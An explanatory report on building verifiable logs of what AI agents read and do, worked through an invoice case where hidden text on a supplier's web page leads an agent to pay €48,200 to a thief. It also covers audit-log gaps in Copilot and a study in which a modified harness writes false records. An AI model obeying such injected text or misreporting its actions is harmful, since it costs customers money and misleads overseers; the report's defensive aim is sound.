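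An identity alert works well for a developer who publishes once a month and remembers doing it, but less well if the attacker gets inside the normal release process. In May 2026, attackers did this to a popular set of JavaScript packages and published 84 malicious versions with valid signatures from Sigstore. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the group behind an industry framework for secure software building, explains that the attestations correctly named the project and the build process. However, the build had been running the attackers' code. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026), an outside researcher found the packages after 20 minutes.

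The invoice case is more like this attack than like a stolen account. A harness could get a short-lived Sigstore identity for each run and use it to sign everything the agent does. The real agent, in the real harness, would then sign the request to pay the thief, so the thief wouldn't need to steal the identity, and an alert about unexpected signers wouldn't go off.

Anyone who relies on a log also has to check that the proof refers to the item they are verifying. NVD's *CVE-2026-22703 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a failure to check this in Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool. Cosign could accept a crafted package of proofs even though the log entry inside did not refer to the software being verified. The developers have fixed the flaw. A bank that asked for inclusion proofs could make the same mistake, and an operator could then attach the proof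 for last month's harmless payment to this month's fraudulent one.

### in-toto, the closest precedent for recording what an agent read

Certificates and signatures identify who vouched for something. Someone investigating the invoice payment also needs to know what went into the decision. The system that comes closest to recording this is *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019), which is designed to protect the whole series of steps that turns source code into a finished program. Signing each step separately leaves gaps, because an attacker can swap a file after one step and before the next.

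In their system, whoever performs a step signs a record of its materials (the files that went in), its products (the files that came out) and its byproducts, such as error messages. Suppose one step approves the file foo.c and the next compiles it. The hash of foo.c recorded as a product of the approval must match the hash recorded as a material of the compilation. If someone changed the file in between, the hashes differ.

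The project's owner also signs a layout, which lists the expected steps, who may perform each one and which files may pass between them. The user's software compares the records with the layout before accepting the program. Torres-Arias and colleagues analysed 30 past attacks and estimated that their three deployments could have addressed between 83% and 100% of them. The estimate assumes that attackers don't get the project owner's key.

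The current format wraps each record in a statement. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields: the version of the format, the subject, the predicate type and the predicate. The subject identifies what the statement is about, by hash. The predicate type indicates which kind of claim follows, and the predicate contains the claim itself. For a record of one step, called a link, the products become the subject and the materials go inside the predicate. Here is the invoice payment in simplified form, with made-up hashes:

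```
type:             in-toto statement, version 1
subject:          payment request         sha256 5e1f...
predicate type:   link
predicate:
  name:           request a payment
  command:        call the model
  materials:      standing instructions   sha256 a310...
                  saved note              sha256 77c2...
                  customer's request      sha256 0d9b...
                  supplier's email        sha256 c84e...
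                  supplier's web page     sha256 19fa...
  byproducts:     token count, warnings
  environment:    model and harness versions
```

Opening the email fits well as an earlier step whose product is the email's text. The hash recorded for that product should match the one listed among the payment's materials. If it doesn't, something changed the email between the mail tool and the model. Compaction also fits, as a step that takes in old messages and produces a summary. An investigator could trace the summary back to those messages if someone had kept them.

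The layout is harder to carry over to agents. A software project can list its steps in advance because it builds each release in much the same way. An agent chooses each step as it goes, so nobody can list beforehand which emails and pages it should read. The customer could still set narrower rules, for example that the materials of any payment must include the supplier's entry in the approved list, and that a new account number needs a record of a phone call. The second rule would have stopped the €48,200 payment, even as an ordinary check in the payment software without in-toto or a log. The signed records would let the customer verify later whether the operator had applied the rule.

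Completeness is a weak point even for software. SLSA's predicate for builds lists the files a build used in a field called "resolvedDependencies" (formerly "materials", as in in-toto). Even at the highest current build level, this list only has to be a best effort. SLSA does require a complete list of the settings that outsiders can pass to the build, and it relies on the build service to fill in the record honestly. A similar split might suit agents, with strict rules for instructions and requests and looser ones for everything the agent finds along the way, but prompt injections usually arrive in the material the agent finds.

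If a software build is reproducible, an independent party can also check it by running it again from the same source, and a different result shows that something interfered. This check doesn't work for agents, because an agent may act differently on identical inputs. A second run that did not pay the thief would therefore prove little about the first.

### Ingredient lists and their admitted gaps

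An SBOM lists a product's software components but not the steps used to build it. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company with good SBOMs can search them to learn which of its products contain that component. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, sets out what an SBOM should contain. It replaces American guidance from 2021. It also applies to AI software and online services, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* notes. New fields include the hash algorithm and the tool that generated the SBOM, according to GRC Report's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Expand Supply Chain Transparency*.

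Two of its changes are relevant to agents. The 2021 guidance allowed a list of top-level components with enough detail to look up the rest. Under the new text, the list should include every component at every depth, as FOSSA's *CISA releases 2026 minimum SBOM elements* explains. The aim is to let users conclude that a program doesn't contain a flawed component if it isn't on the list. The SBOM's author should also state what information is missing, so that readers can distinguish "no further components" from "we don't know".

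An agent's context has the same problem of depth. The saved note about not telephoning came from something the agent read three weeks earlier, so a list that includes the note but not its source stops one level too soon. Declared gaps would also be easy to adopt. An entry could list the model provider's system message and an encrypted summary as present but unknown, which is more honest than leaving them out and more useful to an investigator.

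Automatically generated SBOMs often fall short of the guidance. Yu, Song and colleagues, in *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (2024), ran four popular SBOM generators on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools produced inconsistent lists for the same projects and omitted components, partly because each tool read project files differently. Some silently skipped Python components if the project had not specified their exact versions. The researchers also showed that an attacker could exploit these differences to keep a malicious component off the list.

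A harness could have a similar flaw. If it records only the visible text of a web page but gives the model the full page, including the white letters, the record will omit the sentence that the thief added. The safest approach is therefore to compute the hash as late as possible, on the data that the harness sends to the model.

The largest test of the idea behind SBOMs came in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to write logs. Companies worldwide had to find out whether they were running it. James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google counted more than 35,000 affected packages, over 8% of the main Java collection, in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021). Only about 7,000 of them used Log4j directly, while the rest depended on it through other components, often several levels down.

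SBOMs contributed little to the Log4j response, mainly because few organisations had usable ones. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), noted that nobody had a full list of where Log4j was in use, and that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The Board recommended better SBOM tools, but found that SBOMs at the time described components inconsistently, often lacked version numbers and were hard to process automatically. Even a perfect SBOM would only have shown a company that it had the flawed component. The company needed other records to find out whether an attacker had already exploited the flaw.

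A context record could support the same type of search. If the supplier discovers that a thief has changed its web page, the operator could look up every agent run that read the page and stop any pending payments. But while a software component has a name and version number that everyone shares, a web page may contain today's date or a different advertisement for each visitor, so two agents that read the same false account number may record different hashes. The operator would have to search by web address and time as well as by hash, or search the stored text.

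### Registration does not make a statement true

The internet standard RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (SCITT), combines several of these ideas. In it, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a log for signed statements of any kind, which can contain an SBOM or an in-toto record. They treat Certificate Transparency as one instance of the design.

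In the invoice case, the operator would sign a statement listing the payment and the materials behind it, then send it to a transparency service, a log that ideally belongs to someone else. The service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of conditions for entry. If the statement passes, the service adds it to the log and returns a receipt. This receipt is stronger than the one in the 2013 certificate rules because it includes an inclusion proof and the service may release it only after registering the statement. For long or private material, the operator can submit a statement about its hash and keep the content private.

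The registration policy could enforce some requirements, as browsers do for certificates. A service might reject any payment statement that has no list of materials or doesn't mark its gaps. The policy must be in the log, and the service has to keep enough information for auditors to repeat its checks, so the service can't quietly relax the rules for a favoured client.

None of this tests whether the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues write that issuers can make false statements, on purpose or by mistake, and that registration proves only who made them. A list of materials that omits the saved note would also get a valid receipt. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others. The standard's remedy is for people to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust, which again raises the question of who would reject one.

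Statements may also enter the log in a different order from the one in which their issuers made them, unless the service's policy rules this out. An investigator therefore can't conclude that the agent read the web page before it paid just because the page's entry comes first in the log.

The standard allows several issuers to make statements about the same thing, even conflicting ones. The furniture maker's email provider could register the hash of the message it delivered, and the bank could register the payment request it received. If the operator's account differed from theirs, anyone with access to all three could see the conflict. The log wouldn't show who was right, but the operator would no longer be the only source. Email providers and banks might not take the trouble, since they have no duty to do so in the invoice case and the records would mostly help other people.

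| Condition | Where it holds today | Does it hold for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone refuses unlogged items | Browsers refuse unlogged certificates | Unmet. Banks, payment tools or insurers could do it |
| Entries are small and public | Certificates | Half met. Hashes are small, but the content is long and private |
| Someone knows which entries should exist | Website owners, software developers | Mostly unmet. The supplier knows its own account number but can't see the log |
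| Someone reads the entries | Certificate monitors and rekor-monitor, with lapses | Unmet until someone takes on the job |
| Misuse shows up as an unexpected signer | Sigstore, when an attacker takes over an account | Unmet for prompt injection, because the real agent signs |
| The format has a place for inputs | in-toto | Met |
| The list of inputs is complete | Not guaranteed by SLSA or by SBOM tools | Unmet. It depends on the harness |
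| Someone can specify the allowed inputs in advance | in-toto layouts | Mostly unmet, except for narrow rules such as those for payments |
| Authors declare what they don't know | The 2026 SBOM guidance | Unmet, but easy to adopt |
| Different records use the same name for the same item | Software components, imperfectly | Unmet for web pages |
| Registration shows that a statement is true | Nowhere | Unmet |

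## What would one log entry for an agent's action contain?

The in-toto record of the payment listed five materials with their hashes. The customer could use that list to check whether a particular email was among the agent's inputs. An investigator would also want to know the order in which the model received the items, where each one came from and when, and what the harness did to it before passing it to the model. The fuller record of Monday's payment below uses made-up values and keeps the numbering of the eight-entry log, where the payment request was entry 6 and the bank's confirmation was entry 7.

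```
ENTRY 6: PAYMENT REQUEST
format:          agent action, version 1
run and step:    run 417, step 3, main agent
time:            Monday 09:14:02
model:           requested "Model X"; server reported "Model X, build 0512"
settings:        temperature 1.0; output limit 4,000 tokens
harness:         version 4.2
content store:   operator's archive, files named by hash
whole request:   f2d8...
```

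context, in order:
 1  provider's system message
      role: system           source: model provider
      hash: unknown          gap: added on the provider's server
 2  tool definitions (mail, browser, payments)
      role: tools            source: operator; bank's tool server
      arrived: 09:08:30      given: 3be7...
 3  standing instructions
      role: instructions     source: operator, revision 12
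      arrived: 09:08:30      given: a310...
 4  saved note
      role: instructions     source: agent memory, written in run 288
      arrived: 09:08:30      given: 77c2...
 5  customer's request
      role: user             source: furniture maker, accounts office
      arrived: 09:09:10      given: 0d9b...
 6  reasoning and call: open newest message
      role: model            source: step 1 of this run
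      arrived: 09:09:40      given: 52aa...   (reasoning encrypted)
 7  supplier's email
      role: tool result      source: mail server, message 88213
      arrived: 09:10:05      given: c84e...   fetched: 8a41...
 8  reasoning and call: open link
      role: model            source: step 2 of this run
      arrived: 09:11:50      given: e60d...   (reasoning encrypted)
 9  supplier's web page
      role: tool result      source: supplier's site, payments page
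      arrived: 09:12:20      given: 19fa...   fetched: d570...
      changes: converted to text, cut after 20,000 characters

proposed call:   pay €48,200 to account ending 7731     5e1f...
permission:      allowed (approved supplier, under €50,000)
previous entry:  b96c...
signature:       operator's harness key

ENTRY 7: BANK'S CONFIRMATION
time:            Monday 09:14:09
request:         entry 6
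executed call:   pay €48,200 to account ending 7731     5e1f...
result:          accepted, payment number 60391         a7d3...
previous entry:  7c19...
signature:       operator's harness key
```

"Given" is the hash of the text that the model received, and "fetched" is the hash of the data as the harness downloaded it. Each hash is also the name of the file in the operator's archive that stores the content. The role is the label the harness gave the item when passing it to the model. In this run the harness loaded the saved note together with the operator's instructions, so the model may have given both the same weight.

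The payment takes two entries because the harness should log the request before the money moves. If it logged everything together after the bank answered, it couldn't hold the payment until it had an inclusion proof. Two entries also separate the call the model proposed from the call the harness executed. The calls are identical here, but a payment tool might fill in a missing currency, or a human approver might correct the account number.

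The entry names the model twice because the server may not run exactly the model that the harness requested. OpenTelemetry also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response. It has fields for settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. The provider's name in OpenTelemetry's records is only a best guess, because many companies offer their models through an interface that looks like OpenAI's.

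Several people have proposed formats for agent records as Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and each version expires after at most six months. None of the drafts discussed here is an IETF standard. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (2026) defines the format closest to the example, which covers an agent's whole session. In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele explained that they proposed it because no standard for such records existed.

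### Whole context or a list of items?

Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that early versions of OpenTelemetry logged every message as a separate event. Long conversations produced so many small events that people struggled to search them and match them up. Version 1.37 replaced the events with three lists, one each for the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages.

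A record of the whole context also covers text outside any item, such as the separators and reminders that a harness inserts between messages. But the supplier couldn't use a hash of the whole request, because it has only its own email. With a hash for each item, the supplier could check its email without the rest of the request, and the operator could search for other runs that received the same text.

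The example entry therefore has both a list and a hash. Anyone with access to the archive and the right version of the harness can reassemble items 2 to 9, hash the result and compare it with the logged hash, f2d8. If the hashes differ, the list is incomplete or in the wrong order. If they match, the list covers everything the harness sent. The check doesn't cover item 1, which the provider adds later.

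### Content or hash?

The customer can use a hash to check a copy of an email, but nobody can recover the email from the hash. An operator that turns on OpenTelemetry's content recording can put the text in the monitoring data, or store it elsewhere and record a reference. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive or bulky data, though its April 2026 text still listed a common format for the references as unfinished work. A reference that includes a hash is better than a file path alone, because the hash lets a reader detect whether someone has replaced the file.

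OpenTelemetry also lets operators shorten messages or run their own code on the text before storing it, for example to remove passwords. It recommends recording the text as that code leaves it. The stored text may therefore differ from what the model received. The harness should compute the hash before any such editing, and the entry should mark the stored copy as edited. Otherwise, an investigator who finds that the hash doesn't match the stored text can't tell routine editing from tampering.

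### The bytes fetched or the text received?

A web page arrives as code, with menus, scripts and formatting. The harness usually converts it to plain text and cuts off the end if it is too long. Suppose the new account number comes 21,000 characters into the text, and the harness cuts the text off after 20,000. The download contains the number, but the model never receives it. An investigator who had only the download might wrongly blame the page.

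White text on a white background causes a similar problem, because some converters drop it and others keep it. An investigator who had only the download would need to run the same version of the converter with the same settings to find out whether the agent received the text.

Recording only the hash of the converted text, c84e, creates a different problem, because an outsider with a genuine copy of the original message couldn't match it to the log entry. The supplier's email provider, for example, holds the original with its headers and formatting, and the hash of that message would match 8a41 but not c84e. Recording both hashes with a short note of the changes solves both problems and adds little to the entry.

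### Why the same data must produce the same bytes

A hash depends on every byte, including ones that make no difference to the meaning. These two lines describe the same payment:

```
{"amount":48200,"currency":"EUR"}
{"currency": "EUR", "amount": 48200.0}
```

Most programs would read the two lines identically, but their SHA-256 hashes differ. If the operator's software hashed the first line and the customer's software rebuilt the second from a database, the customer would see a mismatch and might accuse an honest operator of tampering.

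The usual remedy is a canonical form, a set of rules that leaves only one way to write the data. RFC 8785 does this for JSON, the text format in the example. It sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and sets one way to write numbers, so the second line becomes the first. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, uses RFC 8785 for a hash chain of agent actions. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) requires an equivalent set of rules for CBOR, a compact binary format.

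An operator could instead store the exact bytes it signed and never rebuild them. This works until a database or export tool rewrites the file. The record then fails the signature check even though its content is the same.

The hash also has to cover every field that matters. *The Agent Record* (2026), an Internet-Draft whose only named author is "Maintainer", describes a working system that failed to do this. Agents could dispute each other's claims, but the signature on a dispute didn't cover which claim it was about. In the invoice case, this would be like signing the amount but not the account number.

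A field that certifies data can't be part of that data. For example, the signature in entry 6 covers everything above it but not itself. Hood's draft appears to break this rule. It requires the log entry for a new agent to contain the agent's identity document and be filed under that document's hash. The platform then adds the log's receipt to the document and hashes the result to get the agent's identifier. Adding the receipt changes the hash, so under the draft as written, the entry and the agent would have different identifiers.

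### Summaries, memories and sub-agents

Suppose the harness had compacted the conversation before the payment and replaced the email with one line of summary: "Supplier has moved to account ending 7731, no call needed." The payment entry should list the summary but not the email, because the email was no longer in the model's context. When the harness makes the summary, it should write a separate entry with the model and instructions used, the hashes of the items replaced, and the hash of the new text. An investigator could then see whether "no call needed" came from the supplier or from the summarising model. With Codex that isn't always possible, because the operator can't read the encrypted part of the compacted history.

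Each memory needs a similar link to the run that wrote it, so the example lists run 288 as the source of the saved note. The entry for that run would show what the agent had read when it wrote the note, perhaps an earlier email from the thief. When a harness searches a large memory store and loads only a few lines, the entry should include the hash of those lines as well as the version of the store.

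*The Agent Record* covers part of this with seals. When an agent finishes a session, it logs the SHA-256 hash of its memory. At the start of the next session, the agent or anyone else who has the memory can hash it again and compare the two hashes to check whether it has changed. This would reveal whether someone at the furniture maker had edited the note in the store. But as the draft also acknowledges, a matching hash doesn't show that the memory is true, so the seal wouldn't help if the thief had persuaded the agent to write a false note.

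A log entry can omit an input that a sub-agent read. Suppose the main agent had asked a sub-agent to inspect the web page. The sub-agent would work in its own context and might return only "account number confirmed". The payment entry would then include that message as a tool result, but not the page itself. The payment entry therefore needs a pointer to the sub-agent's run, and that run needs its own entries.

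Kirgis and colleagues mention that agents may also run several branches at once. A single sequence of entries can't represent this accurately, because two sub-agents may read different pages in the same second without seeing each other's. Each entry needs to name its parent so that an investigator can reconstruct how the runs branched. The format by Birkholz and colleagues allows this and also lets one entry contain others.

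Completing the entry gets harder when the sub-agent belongs to another company, because the operator has the sub-agent's answer but not the records behind it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, note that existing audit tools often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what to whom. They propose passing audit information along with each request, so that records held by different organisations can later be combined.

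### Screenshots, hidden instructions and encrypted reasoning

Some agents operate a computer through its screen and receive a screenshot after each click. A clock in the corner changes the screenshot's hash every minute, so searching by hash is even less useful than it is for web pages. The operator has to keep the image as it was after any cropping or shrinking by the harness. Text extracted by another program can't replace the image, because it may leave out faint words that the model could read.

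An operator can record only the existence of instructions that the provider adds on its own server. The provider could return a signed hash of those instructions with each answer. The text would stay secret, but a court could later order the provider to produce it and check it against the hash. None of the formats below has a dedicated field for this, and providers have little reason to offer such hashes unless large customers demand them.

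Reasoning is harder to classify. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act. When the harness sends these steps back with the next request, the model's earlier output becomes part of its new context, as in items 6 and 8. Some providers encrypt the steps or return only a summary. The draft *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) has a separate entry type for reasoning, with one field for readable text and another for encrypted text. Its February version acknowledges that auditing encrypted reasoning depends on the provider's help.

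A summary of the model's reasoning needs its own label, which their format lacks. The summary reads like the original reasoning, so without a label an investigator could mistake one for the other and draw conclusions from words the model never used.

### What the Internet-Drafts record about inputs

Birkholz and colleagues use five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. In the invoice case, the supplier's email and web page would both appear as tool results, and the format requires those entries to include the output itself. The format also requires the model's name and provider. This draft is closer to the example entry than any of the others.

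The draft is weaker at recording where inputs came from. A message can only be of type "user" or "assistant", and system prompts count as "user". The operator's standing instructions and the customer's request would therefore get the same label, even though the dispute may depend on which of them told the agent to pay quickly. The draft has no dedicated fields for an input's source, its hash or the tool definitions, and timestamps are optional. Operators may add fields, but other people's software might not be able to process them.

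The signature covers a record of the session, which the February version requires operators to sign at the end or at defined checkpoints. An edit made before signing leaves no trace. An agent that spends money would need a checkpoint before every payment, because otherwise the operator would sign the record only after the money had been spent.

Hood's AGTP-LOG is a log for AGTP, a proposed protocol for traffic between agents, and has little to do with what agents read or do. It must accept five kinds of event, all about an agent's identity: somebody created, suspended, reinstated, deprecated or revoked it. For Monday's payment, the log could show that the purchasing agent existed and was active. Entries are public and must not contain secrets, so invoices don't belong there. The company that runs the log signs every statement in it, outsiders can't submit any, and the rules for witnesses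 are still to come. Customers therefore have less protection from that company than the log has from the agent.

*The Agent Record* is a full transparency log, with a Merkle tree, a hash chain and independent witnesses. Memory is the only input it covers directly, through the seals. It runs at one registry, which has more than 600 AI agents and issues a checkpoint every five minutes. When the August version came out, nobody else had rebuilt the checking software from the description alone. The maintainers' own audit found that an arithmetic shortcut would let their checker accept forged proofs for logs above 2³² entries (about 4.3 billion), a flaw they have since fixed.

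Both logs would also need new signature schemes after the NSA's December warning, because *The Agent Record* uses Ed25519 and Hood allows only elliptic-curve methods.

Other drafts focus on actions. Sharif requires fields for the agent's identity, action type, outcome and trust level. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator signs a record of each important action, and an independent custodian keeps it in a log of the kind RFC 9943 describes. This arrangement would suit the example entry well, whatever format the operator chose for its contents.

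### What today's monitoring records

OpenTelemetry's conventions can capture more about the model's inputs than most of the drafts do. With all the optional settings on, they cover the instructions, the messages in the order sent, the tool definitions, and each tool's arguments and results. Each message has a role, which distinguishes a tool result from a customer's request. The project recommends leaving tool definitions out by default because they can be long. If an outside firm had changed the description of its payment tool, the default log would not show the change.

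The conventions have no hashes or signatures. When an agent searches a document collection, the record should include each document's identifier and relevance score. Like Copilot's file identifiers, these wouldn't show whether someone had edited the document since the search.

The conventions are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. They now also cover memory operations. An operator that builds a long-term record on them should note the version in every entry, or investigators may misread a field that has since been renamed.

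Microsoft's audit records for Copilot list the name, address, type and sensitivity label of each resource behind an answer, whether Copilot read or changed it, and whether a policy blocked access. They also list the model, its version and the plugins in use. An administrator can find out whether Copilot used the public web by checking the record for the Bing search plugin. The listed fields include no hash that would show which version of a file Copilot read.

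| Format | What it would record about the invoice payment | Main gap on inputs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholz and colleagues | Request, email, page, reasoning if available, payment call and result | Source and hash of each input, tool definitions | Individual Internet-Draft, second version August 2026 |
| Hood's AGTP-LOG | That the agent existed and was active | All of the context | Individual Internet-Draft, May version expired on 27 November |
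| *The Agent Record* | Hash of the agent's memory, if it sealed it | Everything except memory | Individual Internet-Draft, in use at one registry |
| OpenTelemetry | Nearly all the text, if the operator turns on every option | Hashes, and text that the operator shortened or edited | In use, still under development |
| Microsoft's Copilot records | Names and addresses of the resources | Text of the prompt, and content of the resources | In use as a commercial product |

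An operator could build most of the example entry from existing parts. It could capture the messages and tool definitions with OpenTelemetry's optional settings, hash them before any editing, write the result in canonical JSON and register it with an independent log. It would have to invent a way to record the rest, mainly the source of each item, the links from summaries and memories to earlier runs, and what the operator can't see. If every operator does this differently, a regulator or insurer will struggle to compare their records.

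## Which alterations and omissions would the log reveal?

Suppose the operator logs entries like the one for Monday's payment, and somebody later wants to change the log. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested which changes different kinds of log would reveal. They built a recorder for AI agents, filled it with artificial events and tampered with the resulting logs.

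### Tampering with a log of 10,000 events

The recorder writes one event for each action the agent takes. Each event has eight groups of fields, which cover the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, what actually ran, its effects, the context, the software versions and who delegated the task. The context group holds hashes of the documents the agent retrieved and pointers to earlier tool results, so it would cover the supplier's email and web page. The researchers don't mention standing instructions or saved memories when they describe this group, so the note about not telephoning might be missing.

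They compared five configurations, each of which adds one layer to the one before:

1. a plain log in JSON
2. the eight groups of fields, in a canonical binary format
3. a hash chain
4. a Merkle tree for every 100 events, with a hash that links each batch to the previous one
5. an anchor, which publishes each batch's linked hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain

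The researchers attacked logs of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two events. The table shows how many attacks out of ten each configuration detected. There were no false alarms.

| Attack | Plain JSON | Structured fields | Hash chain | Merkle trees | Blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder events | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
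| Fork the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The chain did not reveal the edit or the deletion of event 10,000, because no later event contained its hash. This gap matters because, right after a bad payment, the newest event is the one somebody is most likely to want to change.

The Merkle layer closed the gap because the recorder had already stored a tree for the last batch. The test conditions helped. The 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the final event belonged to a finished batch, but on a live log up to 99 of the newest events would still be waiting for a tree. The simulated attacker also left the stored trees alone, though an intruder with full control of the machine could rebuild them.

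Forking the log produces a split view, in which different readers can be shown different versions, and checking either version alone does not reveal the fork. In the full configuration, the researchers compared the second version with the first version's hashes, which were already on the blockchain, and every forked batch differed. This worked because the attacker couldn't change the hashes on the blockchain. An honest witness should catch a fork for the same reason, but the study did not test a witnessed log, signed digests or timestamps.

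Recording an event in the full configuration took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain JSON, though the one event in a hundred that completed a batch took about 30 milliseconds. The delay before anchoring matters more than this small overhead. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to change an event before its hash leaves the machine. The operator can extend this time by anchoring late, so someone outside has to check that the anchors arrive on time.

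### Finding the right event

The researchers also planted failures in the logs and measured the precision of searches for them, meaning the share of results that were relevant. In a prompt-injection scenario, a text search of the plain log for one policy check returned 79 matches, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013). A search for one delegated action returned 13 matches, of which one was correct (0.077). Searching by field returned only the correct event in both cases (1.0).

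Every configuration with structured fields scored 1.0, so the cryptography contributed nothing to this result. An operator could probably get much of the benefit from ordinary monitoring with good fields, such as OpenTelemetry's.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Their events were synthetic, except for 38 from real coding sessions that they used to check speed. They planted the failures and chose the questions themselves, and their baseline was plain JSON instead of a mature audit system. The detection rates follow almost directly from how hash chains and trees work, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed. It doesn't measure how much faster an investigator would solve a real case.

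### Whom each protection guards against

Many operators could use something simpler than a blockchain, and the right choice depends on whom the log's readers distrust. Write-once storage prevents changes and deletions for a set period. A signed digest is a signed hash of a batch of entries. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, produces signed digests for activity in Amazon's cloud. A timestamping authority signs a hash together with the time.

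| Protection | Whom it guards against | Who could still cheat | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | An agent, intruder or employee who wants to change saved entries | An operator that saves a false entry to begin with, or keeps a second store | The operator is investigating its own incident |
| Signed digests | Anyone without the signing key | Whoever holds the key | Everyone trusts the key holder, such as a cloud company with no stake in the dispute |
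| Trusted timestamps | Anyone who invents or changes a record afterwards | An operator that gets timestamps for two versions on the same day | The dispute is about when a record existed |
| Witnessed log | An operator that shows people different histories | An operator with enough dishonest witnesses | The parties accept the same log and witnesses |
| Blockchain anchor | An operator that shows people different histories | An operator that gives each party a different blockchain address | The parties have no log or referee that they all accept |

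Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a blockchain anchor suits parties who agreed on nothing beforehand. They say that a transparency log requires trust in its operator, but this is mainly true of logs without witnesses. If the log has witnesses, the timber supplier can decide afterwards whether to trust them, much as it would have to decide whether to rely on a blockchain.

The blockchain also requires verifiers to agree on which address belongs to the recorder, and in this design the recorder's owner announces it. An operator could give the customer one address and the insurer another, and keep two histories on the same blockchain until the customer and the insurer compared addresses. For the furniture maker, a witnessed log named in its contract with the operator would probably be enough.

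### The files missing from Copilot's audit log

All five protections apply only to what the harness submits for logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had a gap of this kind in 2025.

When Copilot uses a company's file to answer an employee, the audit log should name that file. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents while the audit record omitted the file. He found the problem while Pistachio, a security-training company, was testing a product of its own that relied on the log. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman writes that the omission could happen by chance or a user could cause it on purpose.

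Korman reported the flaw immediately. On 2 August, Microsoft said a full fix would come out on 17 August. On 14 August, it told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. It reasoned that customers didn't need to do anything because they would get the fix automatically.

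According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had pointed out the logging errors before Korman's report, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reported a test in which the records named the files again.

Fixing the logging for new records doesn't restore entries that were never written. A company that wants to know who read a salary file through Copilot in spring 2025 can't treat the lack of an entry as evidence that nobody did, and it may not know this if it missed the news coverage. The OECD's incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), describes no specific harm, but the missing records would also make misuse hard to find.

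A second record of the same reads might have exposed the gap much earlier. Pistachio notes that, by design, the log records a file opened through Copilot only as a Copilot event, not as an ordinary file access. When the Copilot event omitted the file, no other entry in the log showed that it had been read.

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) examined Microsoft's tool for building agents. It found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log omitted four types of change that an attacker might make to an agent, including removing its login requirement and turning off the recording of its conversations. Microsoft fixed the problem by early October, but two of the four types were missing again in tests in November. In March 2026, Microsoft said that its engineers couldn't reproduce the November omissions.

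Datadog Security Labs found the gap by changing a test agent, waiting a day and comparing the log with Microsoft's own list of the events it should contain. An operator could run a similar check every day by having its agent read a test file and confirming that the file appears in the log. This would catch bugs that affect everyone, but not an operator that leaves out one embarrassing note.

### Why better cryptography can't fill the gap

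*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no cryptography applied to the operator's own entries can show that those entries are complete. The proof concerns an agent's actions, but the same reasoning applies to what the agent read.

These records can't establish whether the operator left something the agent read out of the log. Before Monday's payment, the agent may have received only the email and the web page, or it may also have received a saved note that the operator didn't log. The operator submits the same entries in both cases, so the hashes, signatures and witnessed checkpoints can all be identical. Any rule for judging the log from these records must then give the same result in both cases, so a rule that calls the log complete would be wrong if the note was omitted, and a rule that calls it incomplete would be wrong if the agent never received the note.

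Proving that a log has a gap is easier than proving that it has none. One reliable record that the agent read an email proves a gap if the log should contain that email but doesn't. To rule out gaps, the customer needs independent records that would have revealed any missing item.

### False entries and lost texts

A log preserves whatever is written to it, including false entries. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified aider, a coding harness, to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. They also gave the harness a hash chain over its own record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs.

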